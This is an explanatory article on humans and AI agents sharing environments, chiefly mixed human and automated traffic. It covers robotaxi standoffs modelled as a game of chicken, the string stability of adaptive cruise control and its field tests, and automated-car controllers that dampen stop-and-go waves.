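# AI agents sharing an environment with both humans and other AI agents

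## What a mixed population is, and why it is studied on roads

A mixed population is a group in which people and AI agents act in the same environment and affect one another's outcomes. Examples are human traders and trading programs on a stock exchange, and human editors and bots on Wikipedia. Traffic in which some vehicles are automated and people drive the rest is usually called mixed autonomy. The term "automated vehicle" covers cars in which software controls the speed, the steering or both, whether a person is supervising or the driver's seat is empty, so it matters which kind of vehicle a result is about.

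When a driverless car joins a motorway, another car may be coming up in the lane it needs, and one of the two has to make room. The other car, its counterpart in the interaction, may be driven by a person, by the same company's software or by a rival's. These counterparts may respond quite differently to being edged over on, and the merging car has a second or two to decide. One question is what policy (the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes) the car should follow when it may not know what kind of counterpart it faces. Another is what happens on the road as a whole when thousands of cars follow such policies at once and the people around them adjust.

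Driverless taxis from rival companies already meet on public streets. In October 2026 passers-by in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab face to face on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the person filming saw the Waymo keep edging forward while the Cybercab backed up, came forward and backed up again, without breaking the deadlock. The three makes have no channel for agreeing who goes first. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, attributes the trouble to training, because the cars learned to cope with erratic human drivers and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. A few days later Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported a second standoff in the same city. Clips like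 these show that deadlocks happen but not how often, since people rarely film the encounters that go smoothly, and Waymo alone was running in 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### The game of chicken

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for such standoffs called the game of chicken. Each of two drivers prefers that the other yield, and both do worst if neither yields. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell gives car A's result first, then car B's.

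| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A goes** | 1, −2 | −10, −10 |

A best response is the action that serves an agent best, given what the others do. If B is going to yield, A's best response is to go (1 beats 0). If B is going to go, A should yield (−2 beats −10). Usually A can't be sure what B will do. If B yields with probability *p*, going is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average and yielding is worth −2(1 − *p*), so going is better only when *p* is above 8/9. In the same gap, A should therefore go if B yields 95 times in 100, but yield if B yields only 80 times in 100.

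An equilibrium is a situation in which no one gains by changing only their own choice. In the table's two obvious equilibria, one driver goes and the other yields. In a third, each driver chooses at random and yields eight times in nine. The result is poor, because both cars yield in 64 encounters out of 81 and both go in one out of 81.

The payoffs don't determine which of the two tidy equilibria occurs, but a convention can. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if both parties expect it. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is "the merging car waits." If A's software follows that rule while B's makes room for merging cars, both cars stop and stay stuck, even though each is following a sensible rule.

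The game of chicken probably describes only a small part of real driving. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) examined 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo cars, estimated from the cars' movements what each outcome was worth to each party, and checked which game the values matched. The lane change was a game of chicken for the car changing lanes in 4 cases and for the car behind it in 54. For each car, roughly nine cases out of ten or more involved no social dilemma of any kind (a game in which one party's interest conflicts with the joint one). Part of the reason may be that the study scored how gently or forcefully the cars behaved once a lane change had begun, when who yields is often partly settled. The paper also presents the study mainly as a demonstration of method, because the recordings contain inaccuracies. Chicken is best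 read as a model of the minority of encounters that are awkward, such as tight merges and blocked streets.

### Why the parts do not predict the mixture

The table also shows why studying people alone and machines alone isn't enough. Suppose drivers have settled into the third equilibrium, and a company then replaces half of them with automated cars that always yield and look like any other car. If the remaining drivers carried on as before, both cars could go only when two human drivers met, which is a quarter of all encounters. The share of encounters in which both go would therefore fall from 1 in 81 to 1 in 324.

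But drivers who carried on as before would now meet a yielding car 17 times in 18. That is above the 8/9 threshold, so going is the better choice and more of them go. The shift stops when people yield only seven times in nine, because the chance of meeting a yielding car is then back at 8/9. When two people meet, both now go in 4 encounters out of 81, and the rate over the whole road is 1 in 81 again. A road with only machines would have no such encounters, yet the half-and-half road is as dangerous as the road with only people. Real drivers surely adjust less neatly, but any forecast that holds their behaviour fixed leaves out the adjustment that cancelled the whole gain here.

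*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research from several disciplines, gives a general account of why such groups produce different results from all-human ones. Machines act differently from people, even when nobody knows they are there. People also treat machines differently from other people, and machines interact with one another. Finally, the presence of machines can change how people behave towards each other, as it did in the example. Research on driving provides some evidence that people treat machines differently. Chung and colleagues estimate that human drivers in the Waymo recordings chose more consistently when the other car was automated than when a person was driving it. They also cite field experiments in which drivers responded differently to an automated car only if they could recognise it as one.

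The review sorts its cases mainly under competition, coordination, cooperation and contagion, with collective decision-making as a fifth heading. Under most of these headings, adding machines can improve or worsen the outcome. In competition, fast trading programs generally bring prices closer to their proper level, but they also react alike to the same news, and they worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, though they did not cause it. Contagion is the spread of information and behaviour through a network. On Twitter, automated accounts attracted fewer followers than people did but still helped to set off large cascades of sharing.

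*The art of compensation*, a 2024 modelling study, reports a result similar to the chicken one for teams that must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. When the risk is high, replacing some members with very cooperative artificial agents can lead the remaining human members, who adapt their behaviour, to contribute less, though the team may still avoid the loss.

*Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) describes a small experiment in which 30 players, each assigned one of three colours, swapped places with neighbours on a network to bring their own colour together. When all the players were people, they reached the full score in all four games. Groups of 15 people and 15 software agents scored lower on average than both the all-human groups and simulated groups of 30 agents. The people did not know that agents had joined.

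The experiment's design limits how much this result can support. Only 13 games included people, and the all-human ones came first. More important, the researchers had fitted the agents to human play in an earlier game with a different reward, so the agents kept asking for swaps that broke up clusters that now earned the people points. The experiment is good evidence that agents modelled on people can fail alongside people when the goals differ, but weak evidence that mixing itself does harm.

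### Why roads

Tsvetkova and colleagues leave out mixed traffic flow because other surveys cover it, but much of the hard measurement has been done there. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) argues that automated cars provide real-world data for thinking about how people and increasingly independent AI agents interact, and that a period of transition makes the points of friction easy to see. The paper is short and conceptual, and it makes this claim conditional on the parallel between automated cars and AI agents holding.

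The practical case for studying mixed populations on roads is stronger. A car encounters many strangers on every trip, and each encounter is short and allows few possible moves. Researchers can also measure positions precisely. Waymo's public recordings log every tracked object ten times a second, and almost 300 cameras on roadside poles along the I-24 highway in Nashville, Tennessee, capture more than 150,000 vehicles a day, according to Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*. Researchers can vary the automated share, the fraction of vehicles that are automated, at will in a simulation and within limits on a test track, but not on public roads at large. No large dataset yet follows people and automated cars over time as that share changes, according to a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated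 and Human Traffic*.

Roads are a special case in other ways. Traffic law sets many of the conventions, and drivers have few ways to signal to each other. As Lorente and colleagues point out, designers have also made current automated cars defensive and risk-averse, which is hardly true of trading programs. A finding about following distances may be of little use for understanding agents that bargain in words.

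### Models, simulations and field tests

The evidence from roads comes in three kinds. Mathematical models describe driving with equations, so researchers can prove what follows from a given rule and find which assumption is responsible. They can't show that drivers obey the rule. In the simplest "follow-the-leader" model that Piccoli describes, a driver's acceleration is the difference in speed from the car ahead, divided by the gap. When the speeds match, acceleration is zero whatever the gap, so a simulated driver will stay a hand's breadth behind the next car. But a model can be useful for studying traffic even if it describes individual drivers inaccurately. One that combines this rule with a preferred speed for each gap reproduces the stop-and-go waves of real traffic.

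Simulation handles more detail and can reach conditions that no road yet offers. Chung and colleagues simulated traffic in which 20, 50 and 80 percent of vehicles were automated and each vehicle tended to copy neighbours of its own type that were doing better. Cooperative driving spread at all three shares. The weakness of simulation is its simulated drivers. Some simulations replay recorded tracks, so the drivers don't react to a car that wasn't in the recording. Others use drivers that react by simple rules, but Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that such drivers are known to misrepresent how people drive. Training the simulated drivers on recordings helps only in part, because of what Rahmani and colleagues call the causality gap. Recordings show what people did around the cars of the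 day, while the user of a simulation wants to know what they would do if those cars behaved differently.

One remedy is to put people in a driving simulator and have them interact with the software in real time. Scarì and colleagues did this for a highway merge, with merges between two human drivers for comparison. This method captures real reactions, including how safe people feel, though participants face no real danger. These studies often have few participants. One of the most influential controllers designed to interact with human drivers was originally tested with eight participants.

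Field tests use real cars and drivers, so they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a model. They are expensive, and what they can show depends on the road. On a closed ring with 22 cars, researchers could switch one car's automation on and off while the same people drove the others, but the ring had no junctions, second lane or drivers from outside the experiment. The I-24 test of November 2022 had all three, and ran 100 automated cars under human supervision in the morning rush hour. The effect of those cars is hard to isolate, because researchers cannot repeat the same morning without them for comparison.

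Ordinary recordings from public roads avoid the artificial setting, but they contain only what happened near a camera or sensor. None of the 7,636 lane changes that Chung and colleagues studied involved two automated cars. To simulate such meetings, they had to assume that an automated car treats another automated car exactly as it treats a person, and the standoffs in Austin give some reason to doubt that.

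## How small speed changes grow into traffic jams

Traffic can jam without an accident, roadworks or a junction. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008). They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, spaced them almost evenly, and asked the drivers to keep to about 30 km/h while following the car ahead safely. The cars circulated smoothly at first. Then small differences in the gaps appeared and grew, and within minutes several drivers had to stop briefly. Five cars now stood in a jam while the rest moved freely at about 40 km/h. As cars pulled away from the front and others arrived at the back, the jam travelled backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h.

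A backward-moving band of slow traffic like this is called a stop-and-go wave. Jams on real highways move backwards at about the same speed, which is good evidence that the small ring reproduced the same process. But the researchers chose conditions in which they expected a jam. Each car had only about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length, which is tight at 30 km/h. Their explanation is that small disturbances die out when traffic is thin and grow once the density passes a critical value. If so, a bottleneck such as a slip road matters mainly because it packs the cars more closely.

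### A rule for following the car ahead

Whether a disturbance grows depends on how each driver responds to the car in front. A simple car-following rule captures most of what matters:

acceleration = k₁(gap − minimum gap − τ × speed) + k₂(speed of car ahead − own speed)

The minimum gap is the distance a driver leaves when stopped. The time gap τ (tau), in seconds, sets how much more distance the driver wants as speed rises. At 100 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds adds about 42 metres. The first term corrects the distance, the second matches the speed of the car ahead, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the driver does each. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule to describe adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed, or a set gap to the car ahead when there is one.

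Suppose the car ahead slows by one metre per second and stays at the new speed. The follower's desired gap shrinks by τ metres, so its actual gap can shrink by that much while it slows down. If it reacts so gently that the gap shrinks by more, it must drop below the leader's new speed to widen the gap again. The next car behind then faces a larger drop in speed than the follower did. Quick reactions and long time gaps both make this overshoot less likely.

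### How much a wave grows from one car to the next

The exact condition takes five steps.

1. In steady traffic every car has the same speed and its desired gap, so both terms of the rule are zero. Let *u* be the follower's departure from the steady speed, *w* the leader's, and *g* the departure of the gap from its steady value. With a prime for rate of change, the rule becomes

   u′ = k₁(g − τu) + k₂(w − u), with g′ = w − u

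2. Taking the rate of change of the first equation and substituting for g′ removes the gap:

   u″ + (k₁τ + k₂)u′ + k₁u = k₂w′ + k₁w

3. Now let the leader's speed rise and fall in a regular wave with frequency ω (2π divided by the seconds that one full wave takes). The follower settles into a wave of the same frequency. For such waves, taking a rate of change amounts to multiplying by iω, where i² = −1, so the equation turns into ordinary algebra:

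   u/w = (k₁ + iωk₂) / (k₁ − ω² + iω(k₁τ + k₂))

4. The size of this ratio, *G*, is the factor by which the wave's height changes from one car to the next:

   G² = (k₁² + ω²k₂²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + ω²(k₁τ + k₂)²)

5. The wave doesn't grow if the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

   ω² + k₁(k₁τ² + 2k₂τ − 2) ≥ 0

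The slowest waves are the hardest to contain, because ω² is then close to zero and gives no help. No wave of any frequency grows if

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the next. Suppose each car adjusts its acceleration in proportion to the error in its following gap, with gain k₁, and to the speed difference with the car ahead, with gain k₂. The line is stable if k₁τ² + 2k₂τ is at least 2, where τ is the time gap in seconds. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.4, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives 1.425, so the line is unstable. A gap of 2.1 seconds gives 2.121, so the line is stable. The threshold is a gap of exactly 2 seconds.

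An unstable line of cars amplifies only some waves. At a time gap of 1.5 seconds, waves with a period of less than about 26 seconds shrink. The fastest-growing wave has a period of about 40 seconds and grows by 3 percent per car, which no driver would notice. But after 20 cars it is 1.8 times its original height, and after 50 cars 4.5 times. At a time gap of 2.1 seconds, the same wave shrinks by about 3 percent per car.

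### A line of people and automated cars

Each car in a line multiplies a wave by its own factor, and the combined effect is the product of the factors. Suppose that each human driver amplifies a wave by 1.02 and that each automated car, with a controller built to damp waves, cuts it to 0.8 of its height. Eleven human drivers raise the wave to 1.24 times its original height, and one automated car then brings it down to 0.99. An automated car therefore offsets about 11 human drivers, so an automated share of about 8 percent is enough to stop waves from growing.

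This result is attractive because a small minority of cars could calm a whole road, but it depends heavily on the two factors. If people amplify waves by 1.05, the required share rises to about 18 percent, and at 1.10 it is 30 percent. A factor of 0.8 is also hard to achieve. The stable car in the example, with its 2.1-second gap, multiplies the 40-second wave by only 0.97. Such a car offsets one or two people, and the required share is then about 39 percent. To reach 0.8 with the same k₁ and k₂, it would have to follow at a time gap of more than 4 seconds. A car can therefore be string stable and still do little to calm other drivers. If the automated cars themselves amplify waves, no share of them is large enough.

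### What the calculation leaves out

The model's most serious omission is delay. If a car registers the gap and the leader's speed *d* seconds late, the right-hand side of the stability condition rises from 2 to at least 2 + 2d(k₁τ + k₂). In the example with the 2.1-second gap, a delay of just over a tenth of a second makes the line of cars unstable.

The calculation also assumes small disturbances. Real waves stop growing at some point, as the jam on the ring did, because a car can only brake so hard and can't slow down further once it has stopped. The order of the cars therefore matters, and automated cars are more useful spread out than bunched together. In the calculation, 100 human drivers followed by nine automated cars pass on a slightly smaller wave than they received. But a dip of 5 km/h would have grown to 36 km/h before reaching the first automated car, and the people in the middle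 would already be in heavy stop-and-go traffic.

A model of a single line of cars with fixed factors leaves out lane changes. A car that moves into a gap creates a new disturbance, and one that leaves the lane opens up room. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, traced waves through 47 hours of recordings from the I-24 highway in Nashville. The waves formed, merged, split and died out, and they moved less regularly in the outer lanes, perhaps because traffic was joining and leaving there. The single-line model can't reproduce this pattern.

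Adaptive cruise control (ACC) also responds to lane changes in ways that the simple rule of keeping a constant time gap doesn't predict. In *Modeling Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) on Multi-Lane Facilities*, Yang, Badhrudeen and Kan (2024) had a slower car move in front of one using ACC. The ACC car lost less speed than the rule predicted because it followed at a shorter gap for a while instead of braking hard to restore the full one. That should soften the disturbance for the cars behind.

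### Tests of commercial cruise control

Early simulations of ACC gave optimistic results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews several, including one in which congestion almost disappeared when 20 percent of vehicles had a particular ACC controller. But these simulations relied on assumptions about how the controllers worked, because manufacturers keep the details secret.

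In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven commercially available models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. They drove the cars for over 1,200 miles behind a lead car that changed speed on a set schedule. From satellite positioning data, they estimated k₁, k₂, the time gap and the delay for each model at its shortest and longest following settings. All seven were string unstable at both settings. The table puts some of their estimates into the stability condition but leaves out the delay, which would make the systems even less stable.

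| Car and following setting | τ (seconds) | k₁ | k₂ | k₁τ² + 2k₂τ (2 or more is stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size sedan, shortest | 0.82 | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.59 |
| Full-size sedan, longest | 2.05 | 0.012 | 0.167 | 0.74 |
| Compact SUV, longest | 1.85 | 0.022 | 0.221 | 0.89 |
| Full-size SUV, shortest | 0.55 | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.30 |

The last two rows are the best and worst results of the 14, so none of the cars came close. The sedan's two rows also show why a longer setting helped so little. Its time gap more than doubled, but its much weaker responses cancelled most of the benefit.

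The researchers then checked the finding with a line of real cars. Seven of the sedans, with ACC on its shortest setting, followed a lead car that slowed by 6 mph from 50 mph. Each sedan braked harder than the car in front, and the last had slowed by 25 mph when its ACC switched off and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed grew by an average of about 23 percent per car. A car that cuts waves to 0.8 of their size could offset 11 of the human drivers in the earlier example, but only one of these sedans.

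This is strong evidence about those car models. The test with a line of real cars matters most because it doesn't depend on the car-following rule being right, and the rule had predicted a milder result of 21 mph. The evidence about ACC in general is weaker because the sample included only two makers. The test also had no human drivers for comparison, so, as Gunter and colleagues point out, ACC might still have done better than people.

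European tests broadly agree. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) finds ACC string unstable in lines of five and ten commercial cars on test tracks in Sweden and Hungary, though Audi, Jaguar and Tesla cars amplified disturbances least. Korbmacher and colleagues report that one team drove seven ACC cars in a line on public roads for almost 500 km and found that lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk collisions. The instability also wastes energy. *Energy-based Assessment and Driving Behavior of ACC Systems and Humans Inside Platoons* (2023) finds that commercial ACC can raise the energy demand of cars further back, although it performs well in steady traffic.

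A manufacturer can design a car-following rule that meets the condition for string stability and still sell a car that amplifies waves. In *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used open-source driving software on a 2019 Honda Civic, which let them inspect how the system worked. One part of the software plans a speed, and another works the accelerator and brakes to achieve it. Even when the plan was string stable, slow control of the accelerator and brakes could make the car string unstable.

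### Newer and electric cars

The 2018 models are now old, and many newer cars are electric. Electric motors deliver force almost instantly and can slow the car smoothly by acting as generators, so electric cars have less of the lag that causes overshoot.

The evidence so far is encouraging but indirect. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used older European test data to compare ten electric and ten combustion cars under ACC. The median electric car strayed from its cruising speed by an average of 0.39 metres per second, compared with 0.66 for the median combustion car, and the electric cars also followed more closely. *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent cars, a 2024 Ford Mustang Mach-E and two 2023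 Kia Niros. With ACC on, the cars varied less in speed, acceleration and spacing in one-pedal mode, in which the car slows markedly as soon as the driver lifts off the accelerator. The paper suggests that combining ACC with one-pedal mode could damp disturbances.

A car that drives smoothly may still not be string stable. It can keep a steady speed on average but slow down slightly more than the car ahead whenever a slow wave arrives, and in a long line that slight growth is enough to cause a jam. Geffen and colleagues studied cars in pairs, and Zhu and colleagues used a line of only four, including the leader. Neither experiment can replace a test that sends a disturbance down a long line of current cars. It is reasonable to expect newer electric models to do better than the 2018 cars, but not to assume that they are stable.

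### Are people any better?

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that human drivers don't always amplify disturbances the way they did in the ring experiment. In an experiment in Hefei, China, 25 people drove in single file along a straight road. In a run at about 39 km/h, no wave formed and small changes in speed faded along the line. The paper attributes this to people varying their time gaps. Above roughly 24 km/h, they more often leave much larger gaps than they need, and the extra room absorbs a slowdown before the next driver has to react.

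The paper contrasts these drivers with a simulated line of ACC cars, in which waves grew and fuel use rose by a factor of 2.7 to 5. The results for the human drivers are more convincing than those for the ACC cars. In three of the four simulated scenarios, the ACC cars' typical acceleration or braking was between 6 and 8.5 metres per second squared, although the simulation capped the ACC's commands at 3. Passengers would not tolerate such a ride for long, so the fuel figures probably exaggerate the harm.

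But the finding about people has some support elsewhere. In *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, 87.5 percent of the estimates for manual driving in the European track tests were on the stable side. Other experiments suggest the opposite, including one in which, as Gunter and colleagues report, phantom jams appeared in a line of 51 human drivers. The conditions may explain some of the disagreement, because the ring fixed the total room available, while drivers in an open line can let the line stretch. So the factor of 1.02 used earlier is best seen as a value for dense traffic, and in lighter traffic people may well damp waves without help.

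This matters for forecasts because the effect of a new ACC car depends on the driver it replaces. Where human drivers damp disturbances, adding cars like the 2018 sedans makes traffic less stable. In traffic as dense as Sugiyama's ring, the effect is less clear, though people would be unlikely to amplify disturbances by as much as 23 percent per car.

### Why the gaps are short

A longer time gap is the simplest way to reduce instability, and manufacturers could program one immediately, but they have several reasons not to. People usually follow at between 1 and 2 seconds, and the international standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC) allows 0.8 to 2.2, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. A car that leaves much more room than its neighbours encourages others to move in front of it, and its driver may well turn the system off. When drivers can choose the gap, many choose the shortest.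 In a 2010 field test cited by Yang and colleagues, the shortest gap, 1.1 seconds, accounted for 50.4 percent of use, and the longest, 2.2 seconds, accounted for 31.1 percent.

Alternatively, a car can keep the gap short and react more strongly. With k₁ at 0.1, a car following at 1.1 seconds needs a k₂ of about 0.85 to be stable, more than twice the value in the worked example and two and a half times the highest in the 2018 tests. Its passengers would feel every small change in the speed of the car ahead. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have put comfort and smoothness first, which makes the systems slow to respond. Each choice is sensible for the person who buys the car, since the drivers behind bear the consequences.

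Longer gaps would also take up more road. If each car and its minimum gap take up 10 metres and traffic flows steadily at 100 km/h, a lane carries about 2,470 cars an hour at a time gap of 1.1 seconds, 1,940 at 1.5 and 1,460 at 2.1. In the worked example, moving from an unstable 1.5 seconds to a stable 2.1 therefore cuts the lane's capacity by about a quarter.

Short settings don't guarantee the higher figures either, because those figures apply only while traffic flows steadily. At the front of a queue, flow depends on how promptly each car pulls away. Yang and colleagues note that ACC's delayed response and limited acceleration can widen the gaps there, so a bottleneck may let fewer cars through when capacity is most needed. More ACC cars of the kind tested so far could therefore make traffic on a busy road less stable and slower to clear. Electric cars may avoid some of these problems.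 The Hyundai Ioniq 5 that Yang and colleagues measured kept a gap of 1.14 seconds at 35 mph on its shortest setting, compared with 1.64 seconds for a petrol Toyota Corolla, and it responded more quickly when another car cut in.

Cars that exchange information by radio can avoid the trade-off between stability and capacity, because a follower learns that the car ahead is braking without waiting for the gap to shrink. Korbmacher and colleagues describe road tests in which such cars followed each other at a time gap of 0.6 seconds, and a four-car comparison in which ordinary ACC was unstable and the connected version was stable. However, the benefit depends on the car ahead having a compatible radio, and widespread adoption still seems distant.

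## How one automated car can calm the drivers behind it

Ordinary adaptive cruise control passes waves on because it tries to restore its gap to the car ahead. An automated car can instead drive at the average speed of the traffic ahead and let the gap vary. The gap opens while the leader is moving fast and closes while the leader is moving slowly. Over a full wave the two cars cover the same distance, but only the leader has to brake. The driver behind the automated car can then follow it at a steady speed, without instructions and perhaps without knowing the car is automated.

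An automated car needs room to absorb a wave, so small waves are much easier to absorb than large ones. If the leader's speed swings by an amount *A* above and below the average, in a regular wave with period *T*, the gap swings by *AT*/2π to either side of its middle value. For a 40-second wave, a speed swing of 5 km/h moves the gap by about 9 metres each way. If the leader instead alternates between a standstill and 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the gap moves by about 32 metres each way, or 64 metres in all.

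The car also needs the right speed. If it drives 1 km/h too slowly, it falls another 17 metres behind every minute and holds up everyone following it. If it drives too fast, it uses up its gap and has to brake for the wave after all.

### The Arizona ring experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested the principle on a ring like Sugiyama's. The track was 260 metres round, a little longer than the original because American cars are bigger, and it held 21 or 22 cars. Software could control the speed of one car while a person steered it. University of Arizona employees drove the others. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. Waves appeared in all three runs, and each lasted at least 45 seconds before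 the researchers tried to damp it.

In run A the controlled car used a rule called FollowerStopper. An observer outside the car chose a desired speed, and the car held that speed unless the gap to the car ahead became too short. The gap limits depended on how fast it was closing on the car ahead.

| Gap when speeds match | Gap when closing at 3 m/s | Speed the rule commands |
|---|---|---|
| over 6 m | over 15 m | the desired speed |
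| 5.25 to 6 m | 9.75 to 15 m | between the leader's speed and the desired speed |
| 4.5 to 5.25 m | 7.5 to 9.75 m | between zero and the leader's speed |
| under 4.5 m | under 7.5 m | zero |

In run B a trained driver did the same job by hand, holding 14 mph and later 16 mph unless safety required a lower speed. Run C used a "PI controller with saturation", a rule that needed no observer. The car aimed for its own average speed over the past 38 seconds, roughly one lap. It raised this target by up to 1 metre per second as the gap to the car ahead grew from 7 to 30 metres, and matched that car's speed when the gap was short.

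The table compares the first period that had a wave with the best period under control. Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed across all cars, and hard braking is the number of events per car per kilometre.

| Run | Speed variation (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 (−81%) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−43%) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
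| B, trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 (−50%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22%) | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C, PI controller | 3.85 → 1.74 (−55%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28%) | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Run A also showed how much the choice of speed matters. At 6.5 metres per second the wave weakened but survived, and at 7.5 it almost vanished. When the observer raised the speed to 8, which was faster than the traffic could go, a wave returned. It faded again when the speed went back to 7.5.

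The wave came back when control ended. In run B, speed variation rose to 2.25, fuel use to 21.6 and hard braking to 9.43, all close to their original levels. This reversal is some of the best evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement. The results from run A are less clear. Speed variation rose only to 1.44 in the last 104 seconds, probably because that average includes the calm traffic before the new wave had grown. Flow in those seconds was 2,133 cars an hour, higher than at any time under control, so the 14 percent gain in flow during run A is hard to interpret. The researchers never switched off the controller in run C.

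The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. Each method had one run, and the table uses the best period under control from each. Telling drivers to close gaps probably made the waves worse than usual, which left more room for improvement. In run C, traffic was also smoother before the wave appeared than it was under control. Before the wave, the cars used 17.7 litres per 100 km and flowed at 2,160 an hour, so the controller undid most of the wave's effect on fuel use but none of its effect on flow.

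Fuel savings in particular may not carry over to milder traffic. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) proposes a controller that needs only the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed, and follows a softened version of that car's movements. In a line of ten cars, the controller cut oscillations by up to 47 percent but fuel use by at most 2.7 percent.

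### What a ring can show about a road

On a ring road, the cars behind the controlled car are also the cars ahead of it, so calming the drivers behind it also reduces the disturbances that reach it. A single controlled car on a highway doesn't get this benefit, because new waves keep arriving from traffic it can't influence.

*How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (2024) treats a ring as equivalent to an endless road on which the same pattern of cars repeats. The Arizona experiment therefore represents a lane in which every 21st or 22nd car, or just under 5 percent, is automated. It is weaker evidence of what one automated car can do alone.

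Theory supports the ring result. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) shows that one controlled car can always stabilise a ring of human drivers, at least for small disturbances. McClain and Bhadani (2025), in *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, added delay to a simulated ring. The delay made waves appear earlier, but one FollowerStopper car still prevented them.

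The automated car's speed still has to be chosen carefully. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) simulated one controlled car among 30 on a 314-metre ring, with simulated drivers fitted to recordings from Sugiyama's experiment. The jam cleared only when the controlled car's preferred speed was below about 6.3 metres per second, and below about 2.5 the car slowed all the traffic to a crawl. The best speed was close to 6.3, so a controller aiming for it has little margin for error before the jam suddenly returns.

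At the best speed, the increase in average speed ranged from 5.6 percent with 36 cars on the ring to 20.5 percent with 28. Small waves still formed among the human drivers, but there were fewer with two evenly spaced controlled cars than with one.

### A controller for the highway

On a highway the right speed changes from minute to minute, and a large gap can disappear when another car moves into it. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, designed a controller for these conditions. It calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

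acceleration = min(safety, target, anticipation)

Any of the three can slow the car down, but the car speeds up only as much as all three allow.

The safety part starts from the highest speed at which the car could still stop in time if the leader braked as hard as possible. A car at speed *v* that brakes at rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. The leader, at speed *v*<sub>L</sub> and with maximum braking *b*<sub>L</sub>, travels *v*<sub>L</sub>²/2*b*<sub>L</sub> before it stops. If the gap is *h* and the car must keep a margin *s*₀, it is safe as long as

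*v*²/2*b* ≤ *h* − *s*₀ + *v*<sub>L</sub>²/2*b*<sub>L</sub>

Solving for *v* gives the safe speed:

*v*<sub>safe</sub> = √[2*b*(*h* − *s*₀ + *v*<sub>L</sub>²/2*b*<sub>L</sub>)]

Suppose an automated car is 20 metres behind a leader travelling at 10 metres per second, the safety margin is 5 metres, and both cars can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The leader needs 10 metres to stop, so the follower has 25 metres after subtracting the margin, and its safe speed is √250, or 15.8 metres per second. This is well above the leader's speed, so the safety part rarely decides the car's speed in ordinary following. It guarantees that the car won't hit its leader only if the car starts from a safe position and nobody makes an unsafe lane change in front of it.

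The target part brings the car towards the speed traffic would have without the wave. With no outside information, the controller averages the speed of the car ahead over about one wave period and adds a little when the gap has grown too long. With a data connection, it can use an estimate from a central server that has data on traffic further ahead.

When the leader is already braking, the anticipation part finds the gentlest steady braking that would avoid a collision if the leader kept slowing at its current rate until it stopped. In the same example, suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and the leader brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The leader would travel 25 metres before stopping, so the follower has 40 metres to stop in and needs to brake at only 10²/(2 × 40) = 1.25 metres per second squared. The driver behind the follower therefore sees a gentler slowdown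 than the leader's.

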